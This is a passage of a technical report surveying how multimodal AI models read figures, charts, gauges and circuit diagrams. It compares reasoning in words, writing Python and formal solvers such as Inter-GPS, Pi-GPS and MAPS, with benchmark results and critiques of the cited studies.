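A model that can't see a triangle might still write `height = 8`, and a solver would compute with that invented value just as it would with a misread one.

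In *Seeing Is Solving*, Croteau and Heffernan tested how often models answer in this situation. They took 376 middle-school problems that can't be solved without the figure from Illustrative Mathematics, a published curriculum. Six models attempted each problem three times with the figure and three times without it. Three were reasoning models (o3, o4-mini and Grok 4) and three were not (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Grok 2 Vision).

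Without the figure, the models declined to answer in 95.4% to 98.9% of attempts. They guessed wrongly in only 0.3% to 3.0%, and a few guesses were right. This is a good result, but the required answer format included a field for whether the problem was solvable, which encourages the model to check. Croteau and Heffernan didn't test a prompt without that field, or one that asked for a program. A harness that requires code might produce more invented values. Asking the model to mark each quantity as visible or missing before it writes code would be a simple precaution.

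The models had more trouble when the figure was present. The best, o4-mini, solved 57.7% of the problems in at least two of its three attempts, and the weakest solved 34.0%. Some models also wrongly declined to answer, as Grok 4 did in 31.7% of these attempts.

Croteau and Heffernan then examined 83 problems that models in only one of the two groups had ever solved. On 68 of these, only reasoning models had succeeded. The raters looked at one failed response from the other group for each of the 68 problems and found that 58 had misread the figure. They also found a misreading in 15 of the 68 correct responses, so a correct final answer doesn't prove that the model read the figure correctly. The problems were chosen because the two groups differed on them, so these shares don't apply to schoolwork in general.

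An unreadable figure may be more dangerous than a missing one. *InSituMeasure* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on photographs of industrial gauges, including some in which dirt, glare or an obstruction hid the pointer or scale. Enough of the gauge often remained visible for the models to give a confident value instead of declining. A model can easily detect that an image is missing, but it has to judge whether a bad photograph shows enough to read, and a solver can't make that judgement for it.

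### How far counting has improved

No one appears to have published a repeat of the visual-equation test on models from late 2026, so the evidence on progress comes from other tests. Most of these use different images and scoring rules, and many deliberately select hard questions. Comparing two models on the same test is therefore more informative than comparing results across tests.

*SITUATE* (2026) summarises a 2025 study in which models counted up to 20 objects of several shapes. The best model was right 60% of the time. The best models were off by only 4% to 5% on average, so a typical wrong count was still plausible.

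*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on much harder counting questions. It gave each model three tries and counted a question as solved if any try was right. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 10.7%, and GPT-6 Astra, a later model from the same company, solved 27.5%, the best result of the eight models.

One question is how many rings in an image match the colour of a marked ring. The answer is 106. GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121 on its three tries, and three other models' answers ranged from 16 to 171. The models' written working looked methodical because it described positions in the image and counted region by region.

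Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered well, so 27.5% isn't an everyday success rate. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) was also designed to test difficult visual tasks, and models scored similarly low. None of six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, got more than two out of five right on any of four counting tasks, while people averaged between four and five. These scores are rough because each task had only five questions.

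Results are better on less selective tests. In *Vision Evals* (2026), run by Roboflow, a company that sells computer-vision software, Gemini 4 Carbon averages 89.4% over five visual tasks and ranks first for counting.

Kelly and colleagues also found that the score for visual questions on their strict reliability measure rose between generations, from 21.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 69.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The real improvement is probably smaller, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was on the panel whose failures determined which questions were kept, which puts it at a disadvantage.

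Strong models count better than they did in 2025, but they can still miscount large or crowded groups of objects. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier studies repeatedly found failures beyond about five objects, and tries to identify which stage of counting fails: recognising the objects, representing how many there are, or putting the number into words. *GroundCount* (2026) adds a separate object detector to find the objects. This report covers that approach later, with other tools.

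### Charts and measuring instruments

Charts are easier than crowded scenes, at least for approximate answers. *PlotGround* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,119 questions about figures in real biology papers whose underlying data had been released. Each question asked for one plotted value, so it required almost no calculation. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came within 5% of the true value on 87.5% of the questions and within 2% on 73.8%.

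The models often gave the nearest labelled number on the axis instead of estimating between labels. In one chart, the labels ran from 0 to 4 and a bar reached 4.99, but half the models answered 4. The models also struggled with logarithmic axes, on which equal distances represent equal ratios. One model read 252.59 as 300, a 19% error that looks small on the chart.

Small reading errors can grow in a calculation. In the sales example from the first section, suppose the bars have no printed values and the model reads the 2025 bar 5% too high, as about 453 instead of 431. Zhang and colleagues would still mark that reading correct, but the calculated growth from 376 would be 20.4% instead of 14.6%. *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (2026) found that on real charts without value labels, models reliably rebuilt the structure of the data table but had trouble with the exact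 values.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a comparison that isolates reading. They gave the coding agent Claude Code 500 questions that it could answer either from a figure or from the table of data behind it. The agent could run code in both cases. Its answers were within 5% of the correct value on 90.0% of the questions with figures and 97.4% with tables, and using the tables cost about a quarter as much. Among the answers within 5%, the median error was 0.39% with figures and 0.001% with tables. If the data behind a chart is available, giving it to the model is better than any method of reading the chart.

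Vision-language models have made the least visible progress on reading measuring instruments. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (BAAI FlagEval team, 2025) tested 18 models on images of gauges, clocks, rulers and meters. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 30.2% of the real photographs correctly. It got the unit right 96.2% of the time and scored 80.2% on digital displays, where it only had to read digits, but it scored 31.5% on dials. Longer reasoning made little difference. One older model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, answered "10:10" for 73% of the real clock photographs. It was probably repeating a pattern from its training data, since clocks in advertisements usually show about that time.

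A year later, the best of the 24 models that Shen and colleagues tested on industrial gauges got both value and unit right only 25.7% of the time, even though they report the best of five runs. The photographs are harder, so this doesn't mean that models have become worse. The models that Shen and colleagues cite as recent, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025. On ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, the top model in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) was right about half the time. These results don't establish how well the models of late 2026 read a gauge, but there is no good evidence yet that the problem is solved.

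### What synthetic images leave out

Choudhury and colleagues isolated counting by controlling everything else in their images. Each type of object had a single, unchanging icon, and nothing was blurred or hidden, so their results are limited evidence about photographed worksheets. *MathReal* (2025) focuses on the photographs pupils take of textbook pages and homework, which include the question itself. A model may misread the text as well as the figure in these photographs, so its near-perfect score on cleanly printed equations might not hold for them.

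Zhang and colleagues note that real scientific figures also differ from generated charts in having several panels, crowded legends and annotations, and unusual axes. In industrial photographs, problems tend to occur together. When Shen and colleagues matched wrong readings to image conditions, a mixture of causes, such as an awkward angle and glare, accounted for 37.1% of the wrong values.

Synthetic images aren't always easier than real ones. The best model in the FlagEval team's tests did slightly worse on generated instruments (26.3%) than on real ones (30.2%), but in *GroundCount*, models counted substantially better on a subset of AI-generated images. A homework assistant would rarely need to count seventeen identical apples, since most real worksheets print the number, so the score of under 12% is a poor guide to how often a model would fail on an ordinary page of algebra.

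The equation test also does not test for most set-up errors. Once a model has counted the icons, the image gives it the equations, so it never has to choose a formula, convert a unit or decide which of several quantities matters. Real geometry, physics and finance problems require all of these, so even a model that counted perfectly could fail those problems.

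## Prompting comparisons between reasoning in words and writing a program

The simplest way to get a model to do its calculations in code is to change the prompt. Researchers ask a model the same questions twice, once requesting a chain of thought and once requesting a program, and compare the scores. In most of these comparisons, the harness runs the program once and scores the number it returns. The model never receives the output, so it can't fix a program that crashes or reconsider an odd result, as it could in the loop between model and sandbox.

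### The original result, on text

*Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and reported an average gain of about 12% over chain of thought across five sets of mathematical word problems and three sets of finance questions. All of the problems were given as text, with tables written out row by row, so the results don't cover errors from misreading images.

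Chen and colleagues' main model was Codex, whose average score rose from 56.7% to 68.9%. The gain was largest on the finance questions. On FinQA, a set of questions about company reports, Codex went from 40.4% to 64.5%. They attributed this gain to the questions' large numbers, often in the millions, which Codex handled badly. Codex also struggled with long repetitive calculations.

Writing programs may help with more than exact arithmetic. Chen and colleagues also let Codex reason in words and then used a calculator to correct the equations in its text. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, this raised the score only from 63.1% to 65.4%, while programs raised it to 71.6%. They attribute the calculator's small gain to the rigid procedure for extracting equations from the text, which missed many of them. They also argue that a program with a named variable for each quantity helps the model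 reason, which would reduce errors in setting up the problem. The experiment doesn't show how much each explanation contributes to the gap between the two methods.

GPT-4 had less to gain on easy problems. Writing programs instead of reasoning in words raised its accuracy from 97.0% to 97.4% on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, and from 92.0% to 97.2% on GSM8K. On FinQA, its accuracy still rose from 58.2% to 74.0%.

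### GPT-4 with a written description of the picture

In 2023, Lu and colleagues tested a text-only version of GPT-4 on MathVista, replacing each image with a caption written by Google's chatbot Bard and any printed text that separate software extracted. GPT-4 and the weaker ChatGPT each received two worked examples and then answered 1,000 questions, either in words or by writing Python.

| Model and input | Words | Program |
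|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, question only | 29.2% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4, with caption and extracted text | 33.2% | 33.9% |
| ChatGPT, question only | 26.8% | 25.1% |
| ChatGPT, with caption and extracted text | 33.2% | 26.8% |

Writing programs instead of reasoning in words let GPT-4 correctly answer at most seven more questions per thousand, while ChatGPT answered 64 fewer. Random guessing scored 17.9%. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that processes images itself, scored 49.9% without running any code, so access to the picture helped far more than access to Python.

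GPT-4's small net gain combines larger gains and losses on different types of question. According to the leaderboard kept by Lu and colleagues, programs raised its score on geometry problems from 31.7% to 39.4%, but lowered its score on questions needing scientific reasoning from 58.2% to 44.3%. Many science questions require a fact or an explanation, which is awkward to express as a program. On questions needing arithmetic, where one would expect the most benefit, the score rose only from 30.9% to 31.7%.

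Poor descriptions probably account for much of this. Bard's caption for one graph of a horizontal line included a hallucinated value, y = 3. GPT-4 still answered that question correctly because it only had to name the type of function, but any program that used the value would have carried the error into its calculations.

### Charts, and programs that do not run

A year later, models could take the chart itself as input. *Are Large Vision Language Models up to the Challenge of Chart Comprehension* (Islam, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) compared reasoning in words with writing a program on ChartQA, a widely used set of questions about charts.

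| Model | Words | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 72.84% | 46.08% |
| GPT-4V | 69.48% | 70.56% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 44.56% | 70.16% |

About 35% of Gemini's attempts produced no working program. If all of those counted as wrong, the remaining 65% must have been right about 71% of the time, which is close to its score when reasoning in words. Gemini's lower score with programs therefore seems to come almost entirely from code that didn't run, rather than from worse reading or reasoning.

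Haiku's gain of more than 25 points with programs may partly reflect a weak baseline, because asking for a chain of thought can itself lower accuracy on charts. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 82.0% on ChartQA when it answered directly but only 41.8% when it reasoned step by step. Prompting it to begin by writing out the chart type and data table brought the score back up to 73.1%. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports much smaller losses for two other models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 83.4% to 79.2%, and InternVL3.5-4B fell from 86.3% to 82.3%.

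Islam and colleagues tested only chain of thought and programs on the three models above, so without direct-answer scores it is unclear which kind of gain Haiku made. A fair test of programs on charts needs to compare direct answers, chain of thought and programs.

Chain of thought seems to do harm mostly when small models read images. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026), a study of many kinds of visual task, found that larger models tend to benefit from reasoning in words, while smaller ones often do worse with it. In *Evaluating Prompting Strategies for Chart Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Naikar and Zhu (2026) gave three GPT models the chart data as text instead of an image, and chain of thought with worked examples was the most accurate of the four prompts they tried.

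### FinMMR: words against programs on financial images

*FinMMR* (Tang, E and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison on images. Its test has 4,300 financial questions in English and Chinese, with tables, charts and diagrams supplied as images. The comparison covers 15 models, one of them (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) both with and without extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before answering.

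The scoring should favour programs, because every answer is a number that must fall within 0.2% of the correct value, and a model that only approximates a product gets no credit. The hard questions should also favour programs, because difficulty depends on how many operations, lines and brackets the reference Python solution contains. Hard questions take 5.34 operations on average, compared with 1.75 for easy ones.

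Here are the published scores, ordered by how much writing a program changed the average score across the three levels. Tang and colleagues ran OpenAI's o1 only on the hard questions to save money.

| Model | Hard, words | Hard, program | All levels, words | All levels, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 17.5% | 27.3% | 36.94% | 45.66% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 37.4% | 44.0% | 56.27% | 58.58% |
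| Pixtral Large | 19.7% | 25.0% | 43.18% | 44.97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 43.3% | 46.2% | 61.38% | 62.07% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 51.0% | 51.4% | 64.00% | 64.02% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 46.5% | 47.3% | 60.86% | 60.30% |
| GPT-4o | 45.4% | 47.8% | 62.24% | 61.24% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.4% | 45.9% | 59.05% | 57.69% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.7% | 47.8% | 63.26% | 61.60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.8% | 48.5% | 63.35% | 61.42% |
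| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 46.0% | 46.0% | 61.31% | 58.92% |
| Grok 2 Vision | 27.8% | 25.5% | 47.46% | 44.72% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.4% | 22.3% | 45.88% | 40.10% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 19.7% | 15.2% | 41.93% | 31.46% |
| QVQ-72B-Preview | 40.3% | 6.2% | 57.13% | 9.43% |
| OpenAI o1 | 48.4% | 44.7% | – | – |

Tang and colleagues conclude that these results "strongly validate the superiority" of programs, especially on hard questions. They report means, which they say exclude QVQ, of 37.64% for programs and 36.20% for words, a gain of 1.44 points.

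The paper's scores don't support that figure. Without QVQ, the hard-question means are 38.99% for programs and 38.00% for words, a gain of 0.99 points. Getting within 0.04 points of the stated means requires also removing o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. After these removals, Qwen-Omni-Turbo alone accounts for more than half of the gain. With every row included, programs do worse than words on hard questions, averaging 36.94% compared with 38.14%.

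Over all three levels, programs scored lower than reasoning in words in 10 of the 15 rows that have a full set of results. Even without QVQ, they lowered the average by about a point. In those 14 rows, they raised scores by 1.3 points on hard questions but lowered them by 2.3 on medium ones and 2.1 on easy ones. Programs therefore seem to help more as calculations get longer, but on this test they gave a net gain only at the hardest level, and a small one. Most of the individual differences are also small. A score near 50% on about a thousand questions has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, so a change of a point or two for one model may well be chance.

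Programs had a clearer advantage in token use. GPT-4o used 0.41 million tokens when writing programs and 0.85 million when reasoning in words, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B saved even more. For most models without extended thinking, writing a program gave about the same accuracy as reasoning in words, with much less text.

### What was wrong with the programs

Tang and colleagues sorted 100 wrong answers that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave when using extended thinking and programs by their main cause. They counted 30 errors of visual perception, 38 of financial knowledge or reasoning, and 32 of numerical computation. The number of computation errors is surprising, since Python did the final calculation.

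The published example of a computation error partly explains this. The question asked for a company's market value. The program correctly multiplied the share price by the number of shares, then divided by a billion and returned 46.184, while the reference answer was about 46,184,055,450. A person would accept "46.184 billion", but the scorer received only 46.184. In this report's terms, this is a reporting error. Tang and colleagues also count precision problems and "numerical hallucination" as computation errors, so the 32 cases are not evidence that Python calculated wrongly or that a better calculator would have helped.

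Their example of a perception error contains a second mistake. A table gave a company's total accounts receivable as 5,658, but the program used 5,058 and returned 21.5 instead of the correct 2.47. Even with the right total, the program would have returned 8.61, because it calculated the relative growth of a percentage, while the reference answer is the difference in percentage points.

Adding up the table's rows would have exposed the misread digit, since 4,592, 1,763, 19 and −716 come to 5,658.

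One of the knowledge errors is harder to catch. In a question about the after-tax cost of a bond, the program applied the tax rate to the interest but not to the cost of issuing the bond. That method gives 7.67%, but the correct answer is 7.55%. A range check would not reject the result, because the program used the right values and 7.67% is plausible.

The labels call for some caution. In another example, the question is what share of a company's leased locations are in Texas. Tang and colleagues say the model wrongly treated "Minnesota, New York" as a single entry of 9 locations instead of 9 for each state. But their reference total of 292 also counts that entry once, because it is the sum of the 211 locations in the table's rows and 81 more abroad mentioned in the accompanying text. The model's program left out those 81, which is enough to explain its wrong answer.

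### Better reading and set-up helped more

Other experiments in *FinMMR* still used Python but varied the input. Many questions came with distractors, which were irrelevant images from the same report. On 207 medium-difficulty questions, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 77.78% with only the relevant images and 64.73% with distractors added.

Tang and colleagues then split the task into two steps. The model first marked each image as useful or useless, then answered the question using only the images it had marked useful. Accuracy rose from 64.73% to 71.56% without any change to the arithmetic. The filter identified the right images for 152 of the 207 questions, and the model answered 124 of those (82%) correctly. It answered about 44% of the other 55 correctly, though some of those questions were probably harder anyway.

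Tang and colleagues also tried to compensate for weak calculation. They took 1,160 questions about tables and had GPT-4o copy each table into text, with vertical bars between the cells. A second model then read the text and wrote a program. GPT-4o alone scored 80.60%. The score rose to 86.72% when the second model was DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that accepts only text, and to 82.24% when it was Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

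Python did the arithmetic in all of these conditions, so better calculation can't explain the differences. DeepSeek-R1 probably chose better formulas, and copying the table as a separate task may also have made GPT-4o read it more accurately. Despite its stated purpose, the experiment tests how well the models read the table and set up the calculation.

A library of financial formulas had a similar effect on the same questions. Tang and colleagues collected 3,133 Python functions with descriptions and let the model choose up to three that seemed relevant. This added 2.76 to 4.31 points for the four models they tried, and took Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking from 83.53% to 86.29%. In one case, a model had counted a company's whole inventory reserve as new income. With a suitable function, it correctly used only the change since the previous year.

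### Why the same prompt helps one model and harms another

Writing a program works better than reasoning in words only if the model writes working code more reliably than it calculates, as the ceiling formula showed. Codex in 2022 was good at code and bad at arithmetic, so it gained a lot from writing programs. GPT-4o in *FinMMR* was decent at both. It gained 2.4 points on hard questions, which had the longest calculations, but lost 3.4 on medium ones and 2.0 on easy ones, where it had less arithmetic to get wrong.

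Models with weak arithmetic don't always gain from writing programs, though. Qwen-Omni-Turbo and Mistral Small 3.1 scored 36.94% and 41.93% when reasoning in words, but writing programs raised Qwen's score by almost 9 points and lowered Mistral's by more than 10. Mistral's loss is most likely due to poor coding, although the scores alone can't confirm this.

Only 10.9% of QVQ's programs ran on the hard questions, and 6.2% of all its programs gave correct answers. The programs that ran were therefore right about 57% of the time, compared with 40.3% for its answers in words, though they may have been for easier questions. Tang and colleagues suspect that training on long reasoning in text had damaged the model's ability to write code. Chen and colleagues suggested something similar in 2022, when a GPT-3 model trained to follow written instructions scored 60.4% on GSM8K with programs and the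 code-focused version scored 71.6%.

Reasoning models also tend to solve the problem in words before they write any code. On the hard questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking scored 51.0% when told to reason in steps, 51.4% when told to write a program, and 53.0% with no instruction about format. When told to write a program, it used 4.48 million tokens, more than ten times as many as most other models. It had probably worked out an answer before it wrote the program, so the program could add little and might introduce an error.

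Running the program only once and taking its output as the answer also prevents the model from correcting mistakes. *FinMMR* did this, so a crash counted as a failure and the model had no opportunity to review the odd result of 21.5. Chen and colleagues had a similar problem with a question about when two trains meet. The program returned 2.05, meaning hours after 11 a.m., but the answer options were clock times. For that set of questions, they gave the output back to the model, which could then convert it to 1:03 p.m. in words. None of these studies compared a single program with repeated attempts on the same questions, so the size of this effect is unknown. A poor score for one-shot programs is therefore weak evidence about systems that let a model read its output and try again.

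### What the comparisons say about newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the FinMMR comparison on the leading models of late 2026. The closest recent work, *From Data to Insights* (Qu and Zhang, 2026), had four small, older models write summaries of charts. In the program condition, one model turned the chart into a Python dictionary of labels and their values. A second model wrote code to calculate totals, minimums and maximums, and the summarising model received the results together with the chart.

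The effect varied with the model and the type of chart, and was often negative. On charts from the Pew Research Center, all four models' summaries scored lower on BLEU with programs than with a direct request. But BLEU counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one, so a summary can have every number right and still score badly. A more informative result is that the small model that made the dictionaries sometimes wrote invalid Python, and Qu and Zhang had to pass those cases to GPT-4o-mini.

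The calculated results also depend on the dictionary being right. The survey *Multimodal Information Fusion for Chart Understanding* (Yi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) recommends programs for questions with a lot of arithmetic, but only once the model has found the right values.

Repeating the comparison on the older chart tests would now reveal little. Surge AI, a company that sells data for training and testing models, considers ChartQA largely solved since the generation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and suspects that many of the remaining errors on older benchmarks come from mistakes in the benchmarks. Surge AI was introducing its own chart test, so it had an incentive to find the older ones too easy. Harder questions leave more room for improvement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90.5% on ChartQA but 55.81% on *ChartQAPro* (2025), which has 1,948 questions on charts from 157 websites, including some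 that can't be answered from the chart.

Requiring the strongest current models to write a single program for every answer would probably help very little on questions like these. They rarely make arithmetic mistakes in calculations of this length, and writing a program when no calculation is needed can introduce coding or formatting mistakes. Smaller models that are weak at arithmetic but write sound code can still benefit. Training can also teach a model when to write code and when to answer in words.

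## Systems that turn the picture into a formal description for a solver

In some systems, the model or a specialised reader only translates the picture into statements in a fixed formal language, such as "this line is 32 long", which is a smaller job than writing free-form Python. A solver that already contains the laws of the subject then does the deduction and calculation. Because the formulas come from the solver, this design should prevent many set-up errors as well as calculation errors, but not errors in reading the picture.

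### One triangle, from picture to answer

*Inter-GPS* (Lu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early system of this kind for school geometry, along with Geometry3K, a test of 3,002 multiple-choice problems from textbooks.

One problem shows a triangle ABC with a line from B to a point D on side AC. The text only asks for y, to the nearest tenth, so everything else has to come from the figure. The formal language has 91 predicates, which are names for shapes, relations and arithmetic functions. A predicate applied to particular points or numbers makes a statement. These are the ones that matter here:

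| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `Find(y)` | The goal, taken from the text |
| `Equals(LengthOf(Line(B,D)), y)` | BD is the unknown length |
| `Equals(LengthOf(Line(A,B)), 32)` | AB is 32 long |
| `Equals(LengthOf(Line(A,B)), LengthOf(Line(B,C)))` | AB and BC are equally long |
| `Equals(MeasureOf(Angle(A,C,B)), 54)` | The angle at C is 54° |
| `PointLiesOnLine(D, Line(A,C))` | D is on side AC |
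| `Perpendicular(Line(B,D), Line(C,D))` | BD meets AC at a right angle |

The solver stores each theorem as a rule with a premise and a conclusion. If R is the set of known statements and the premise of theorem k matches something in it, the solver adds the conclusion:

Rₜ = Rₜ₋₁ + conclusion of k

In this problem, AB = 32 and AB = BC give BC = 32. Triangle BDC has a right angle at D and an angle of 54° at C, so the law of sines gives an equation for y:

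y ÷ sin 54° = 32 ÷ sin 90°

The solution is y = 32 × sin 54° ≈ 25.9, one of the four options. The other three are 18.8, 23.2 and 44.0, the results of 32 × cos 54°, 32 ÷ tan 54° and 32 × tan 54°, so a pupil or a model that picks the wrong trigonometric function will find its answer on the list. A solver working from correctly stated theorems will not pick the wrong function.

Some reading errors are harder to notice than others. If the reader misses the marks showing that AB and BC are equal, the length of BC is unknown and the solver can't find y, so the failure is obvious. If it reads 54° as 64°, the solver returns 28.8 without warning. Inter-GPS then picks the nearest option, 25.9, and the scorer marks the misread problem as correct.

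### What automatic reading costs

Inter-GPS uses hand-written rules to translate the text. For the figure, it finds the points, lines and circles, detects symbols with a neural network, and attaches each symbol to the nearest suitable part. Geometric constraints limit which parts are suitable. For example, it can attach a right-angle mark only to two perpendicular lines.

Geometry3K also includes descriptions written by people, so Lu and colleagues could measure the cost of automatic reading directly:

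| Description of the text | Description of the figure | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Automatic | 57.5% |
| Hand-made | Automatic | 58.0% |
| Automatic | Hand-made | 75.0% |
| Hand-made | Hand-made | 78.3% |

Nearly all of the loss came from reading the figure. The loss is larger than it appears in the table, because the system guessed among the four options whenever it found no solution. In a later comparison, *Pi-GPS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Inter-GPS solves 43.4% of the problems without guessing. Correct guesses on a quarter of the remaining 56.6% would bring the total to almost exactly the published 57.5%. Removing correct guesses from the 78.3% in the same way leaves about 71%, so automatic reading lowered accuracy by roughly 28 points.

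In the earlier formula, a hand-made description sets r to 1 and the solver sets c to 1, which leaves s at about 0.71. The solver therefore failed on nearly three problems in ten even with a perfect description. It had only 17 theorems and couldn't handle many combined shapes and shaded regions. On questions about areas, it scored 62.3% with hand-made descriptions and 30.2% with automatic ones, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

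Using a trained model to predict which theorems to try first cut the average search from 15.1 steps to 7.1 but raised accuracy by only one point.

### Pi-GPS: using the figure to complete the text

Textbook problems often refer to a shape without naming its corners. From "the rectangle is inscribed into the circle", a text parser can produce only `InscribedIn(Rectangle($),Circle($))`, where the dollar signs stand for the missing names. Pi-GPS gives the statement and the figure to a vision-language model, which uses the figure to fill in the names.

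A rule-based verifier then compares the model's statement with the output of a separate diagram reader. It checks that every named point exists, that the corners form a closed shape in the right order, and that their coordinates fit the shape. For example, if the model labels a pentagon A, B, C, D, E but the lines run A, B, D, E, C, the verifier can correct the order. If a statement fails a check, the verifier returns the problem to the model for another try.

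Zhao and colleagues tested how much each part helped on Geometry3K, without guessing:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No missing names filled in | 63.2% |
| Model fills them in, general prompt | 62.4% |
| Model fills them in, prompt for each type of gap | 64.2% |
| The same, with the verifier | 70.6% |

The model's corrections barely helped until a program checked them. With a general prompt, they did slight harm. The fixed language made the check possible because a program can easily test whether `Rectangle(A,B,E,D)` is a closed shape in the figure.

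The solver itself added less. The reasoning model o3-mini scored 66.4% when it solved the problems itself from the completed description, and 70.6% when it only chose the theorems and the solver did the rest. GPT-4o scored 34.8% from the original problems and 36.5% from the formal descriptions. This gain of 1.7 points suggests that GPT-4o's main difficulty was working out the solution, although Zhao and colleagues take the result as evidence that such models struggle to read diagrams.

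Pi-GPS still failed on problems with tangent lines, which its diagram reader often missed, and on problems with unusual wording. It also lacked some basic theorems, such as the theorem that each interior angle of a regular hexagon is 120°.

### MAPS: from a circuit diagram to a simulator

Engineers already have a formal language for circuits. SPICE, a simulation program from the 1970s, takes a netlist, which is a list of components, the points they connect and their values. Here is a netlist for a 10-volt battery and two resistors in a row:

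```
* battery with two resistors
V1 1 0 10
R1 1 2 2000
R2 2 0 3000
.op
.end
```

The second line places a 10-volt source between points 1 and 0, and `.op` asks for the steady voltages and currents. The simulator sets up the equations itself. At point 2, the current arriving through one resistor must equal the current leaving through the other, so the voltage v satisfies

(10 − v) ÷ 2000 = v ÷ 3000

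and v is 6 volts.

In *MAPS*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to turn circuit diagrams into SPICE netlists. Real diagrams with matching netlists are scarce, so they generated 20,000 artificial pairs for training and testing. When a diagram labels a resistor only as R₁ and the text gives its value, GPT-4V adds the value to the netlist. The simulator ngspice then runs the netlist, and GPT-4V writes the answer from the results.

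On 79 textbook problems, GPT-4V alone got 7.6% right, and MAPS raised this to 32.9%. Zhu and colleagues examined 20 of the remaining errors and traced 18 to the translation. The trained reader produced a netlist with the right simulation results for 85.4% of artificial diagrams but only 53.3% of real ones. It got all the component values right in 87.0% of the real diagrams, so its main mistakes were probably in how the parts were connected. However, the test used only 20 real diagrams.

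### Later circuit systems

By the end of 2025, models did much better without help. In *Enhancing Large Language Model-Based Systems for End-to-End Circuit Analysis Problem Solving*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro alone solved 66 of 83 undergraduate circuit problems (79.5%). When it misread a diagram, it typically reversed the plus and minus ends of a source. Their system therefore finds each source with an object detector, cuts it out of the diagram and asks Gemini to read its direction again without the surrounding wires.

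Gemini then solves the problem in words and also writes a netlist for ngspice. The system accepts the two answers if they agree and otherwise runs both again. A person can examine disagreements that persist. With these additions, the system solved 81 of the 83 problems (97.6%). On hand-drawn versions of 66 problems, accuracy rose from 61–71% to 89–92%, depending on the drawing. On 43 problems from another textbook, it rose from 58.1% to 83.7%.

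Looking at each source separately matters because Gemini supplies both answers, and they can agree even when both contain the same reversed battery. Circuit recognition was still the main cause of the remaining errors.

*SPARC* (Sadia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses questions that need more than one simulation, such as how an output voltage changes when a switch stays on for longer. One language-model agent plans the simulations, and others fill in the component values, the type of analysis and the measurements to report. If ngspice stops with an error, another agent identifies the faulty part, and the system rewrites only that. SPARC reached 83% accuracy, compared with about 51% for the best existing models.

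In its main tests, though, SPARC received a correct netlist along with the diagram, so the 83% doesn't reflect most errors in reading the diagram. Sadia and colleagues cite a diagram reader with an F1 score of up to 90.19, which penalizes both missed and falsely added items. At that score, many circuits can still contain a mistake, and one wrong connection may make the answer wrong.

*Sketch2Sim* (2026) handles every step from a hand-drawn circuit to the solver, using a specialised detector instead of a general model. It writes each component's type, value and connection points next to its symbol on the drawing, so a user can compare the netlist with the original.

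### What a fixed language gains and loses against Python

MAPS provides the most direct comparison with free Python, on 20 of its problems. The full system solved 55% of them. When GPT-4V received the same netlist but had to write its own Python program instead of using the simulator, it solved 15%, no more than with neither tool. Since the netlist was the same, the difference came from setting up the circuit equations and turning them into working code. This strongly supports solvers with built-in laws, but the comparison is only 11 problems against 3, and GPT-4V is now several generations behind current models, which write much better code.

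A formal description is also easier to check than a program. Each line corresponds to something in the picture, so a user can confirm that R2 connects points 2 and 0 without following an algorithm. Free-form Python mixes values, formulas and the model's shortcuts together, so a general checking program can verify little of it. In their survey, Yang and colleagues accordingly treat executable checks as a separate level of evaluation, beyond checking the answer or the written steps.

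Relying on a formal solver limits the kinds of problems a system can handle. MAPS failed on nearly all of the 24 problems about simplifying resistor networks because the simulator couldn't run the circuits as drawn. An engineer could attach a one-ampere source and measure the voltage, which would numerically equal the resistance, but MAPS's fixed procedure had no such step. Sadia and colleagues excluded conceptual questions, open-ended design tasks and questions that depend on a manufacturer's data sheet. A model that writes Python can at least attempt some of these.

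A rigid format can also lead a system to make up values. SPICE requires a value for every component, so SPARC fills in a default when neither the diagram nor the question gives one. The answer may then depend on this default, although it is at least visible in the netlist.

Even when the netlist starts out correct, a model may introduce errors when editing it. *NetlistBench* (2026) found that reasoning improves netlist editing but doesn't make it reliable, and recommends checking the circuit's structure after every edit.

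### Redrawing the image to expose reading errors

None of the checks so far compares the description with the whole picture. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *RECODE*, do this by having Gemini 2.5 Pro write Python that redraws the image. The model first extracts the text, then writes five programs, and the system runs them all. It keeps the one whose drawing has the smallest mean squared error, the average squared difference between the N pixel values in the original and the copy:

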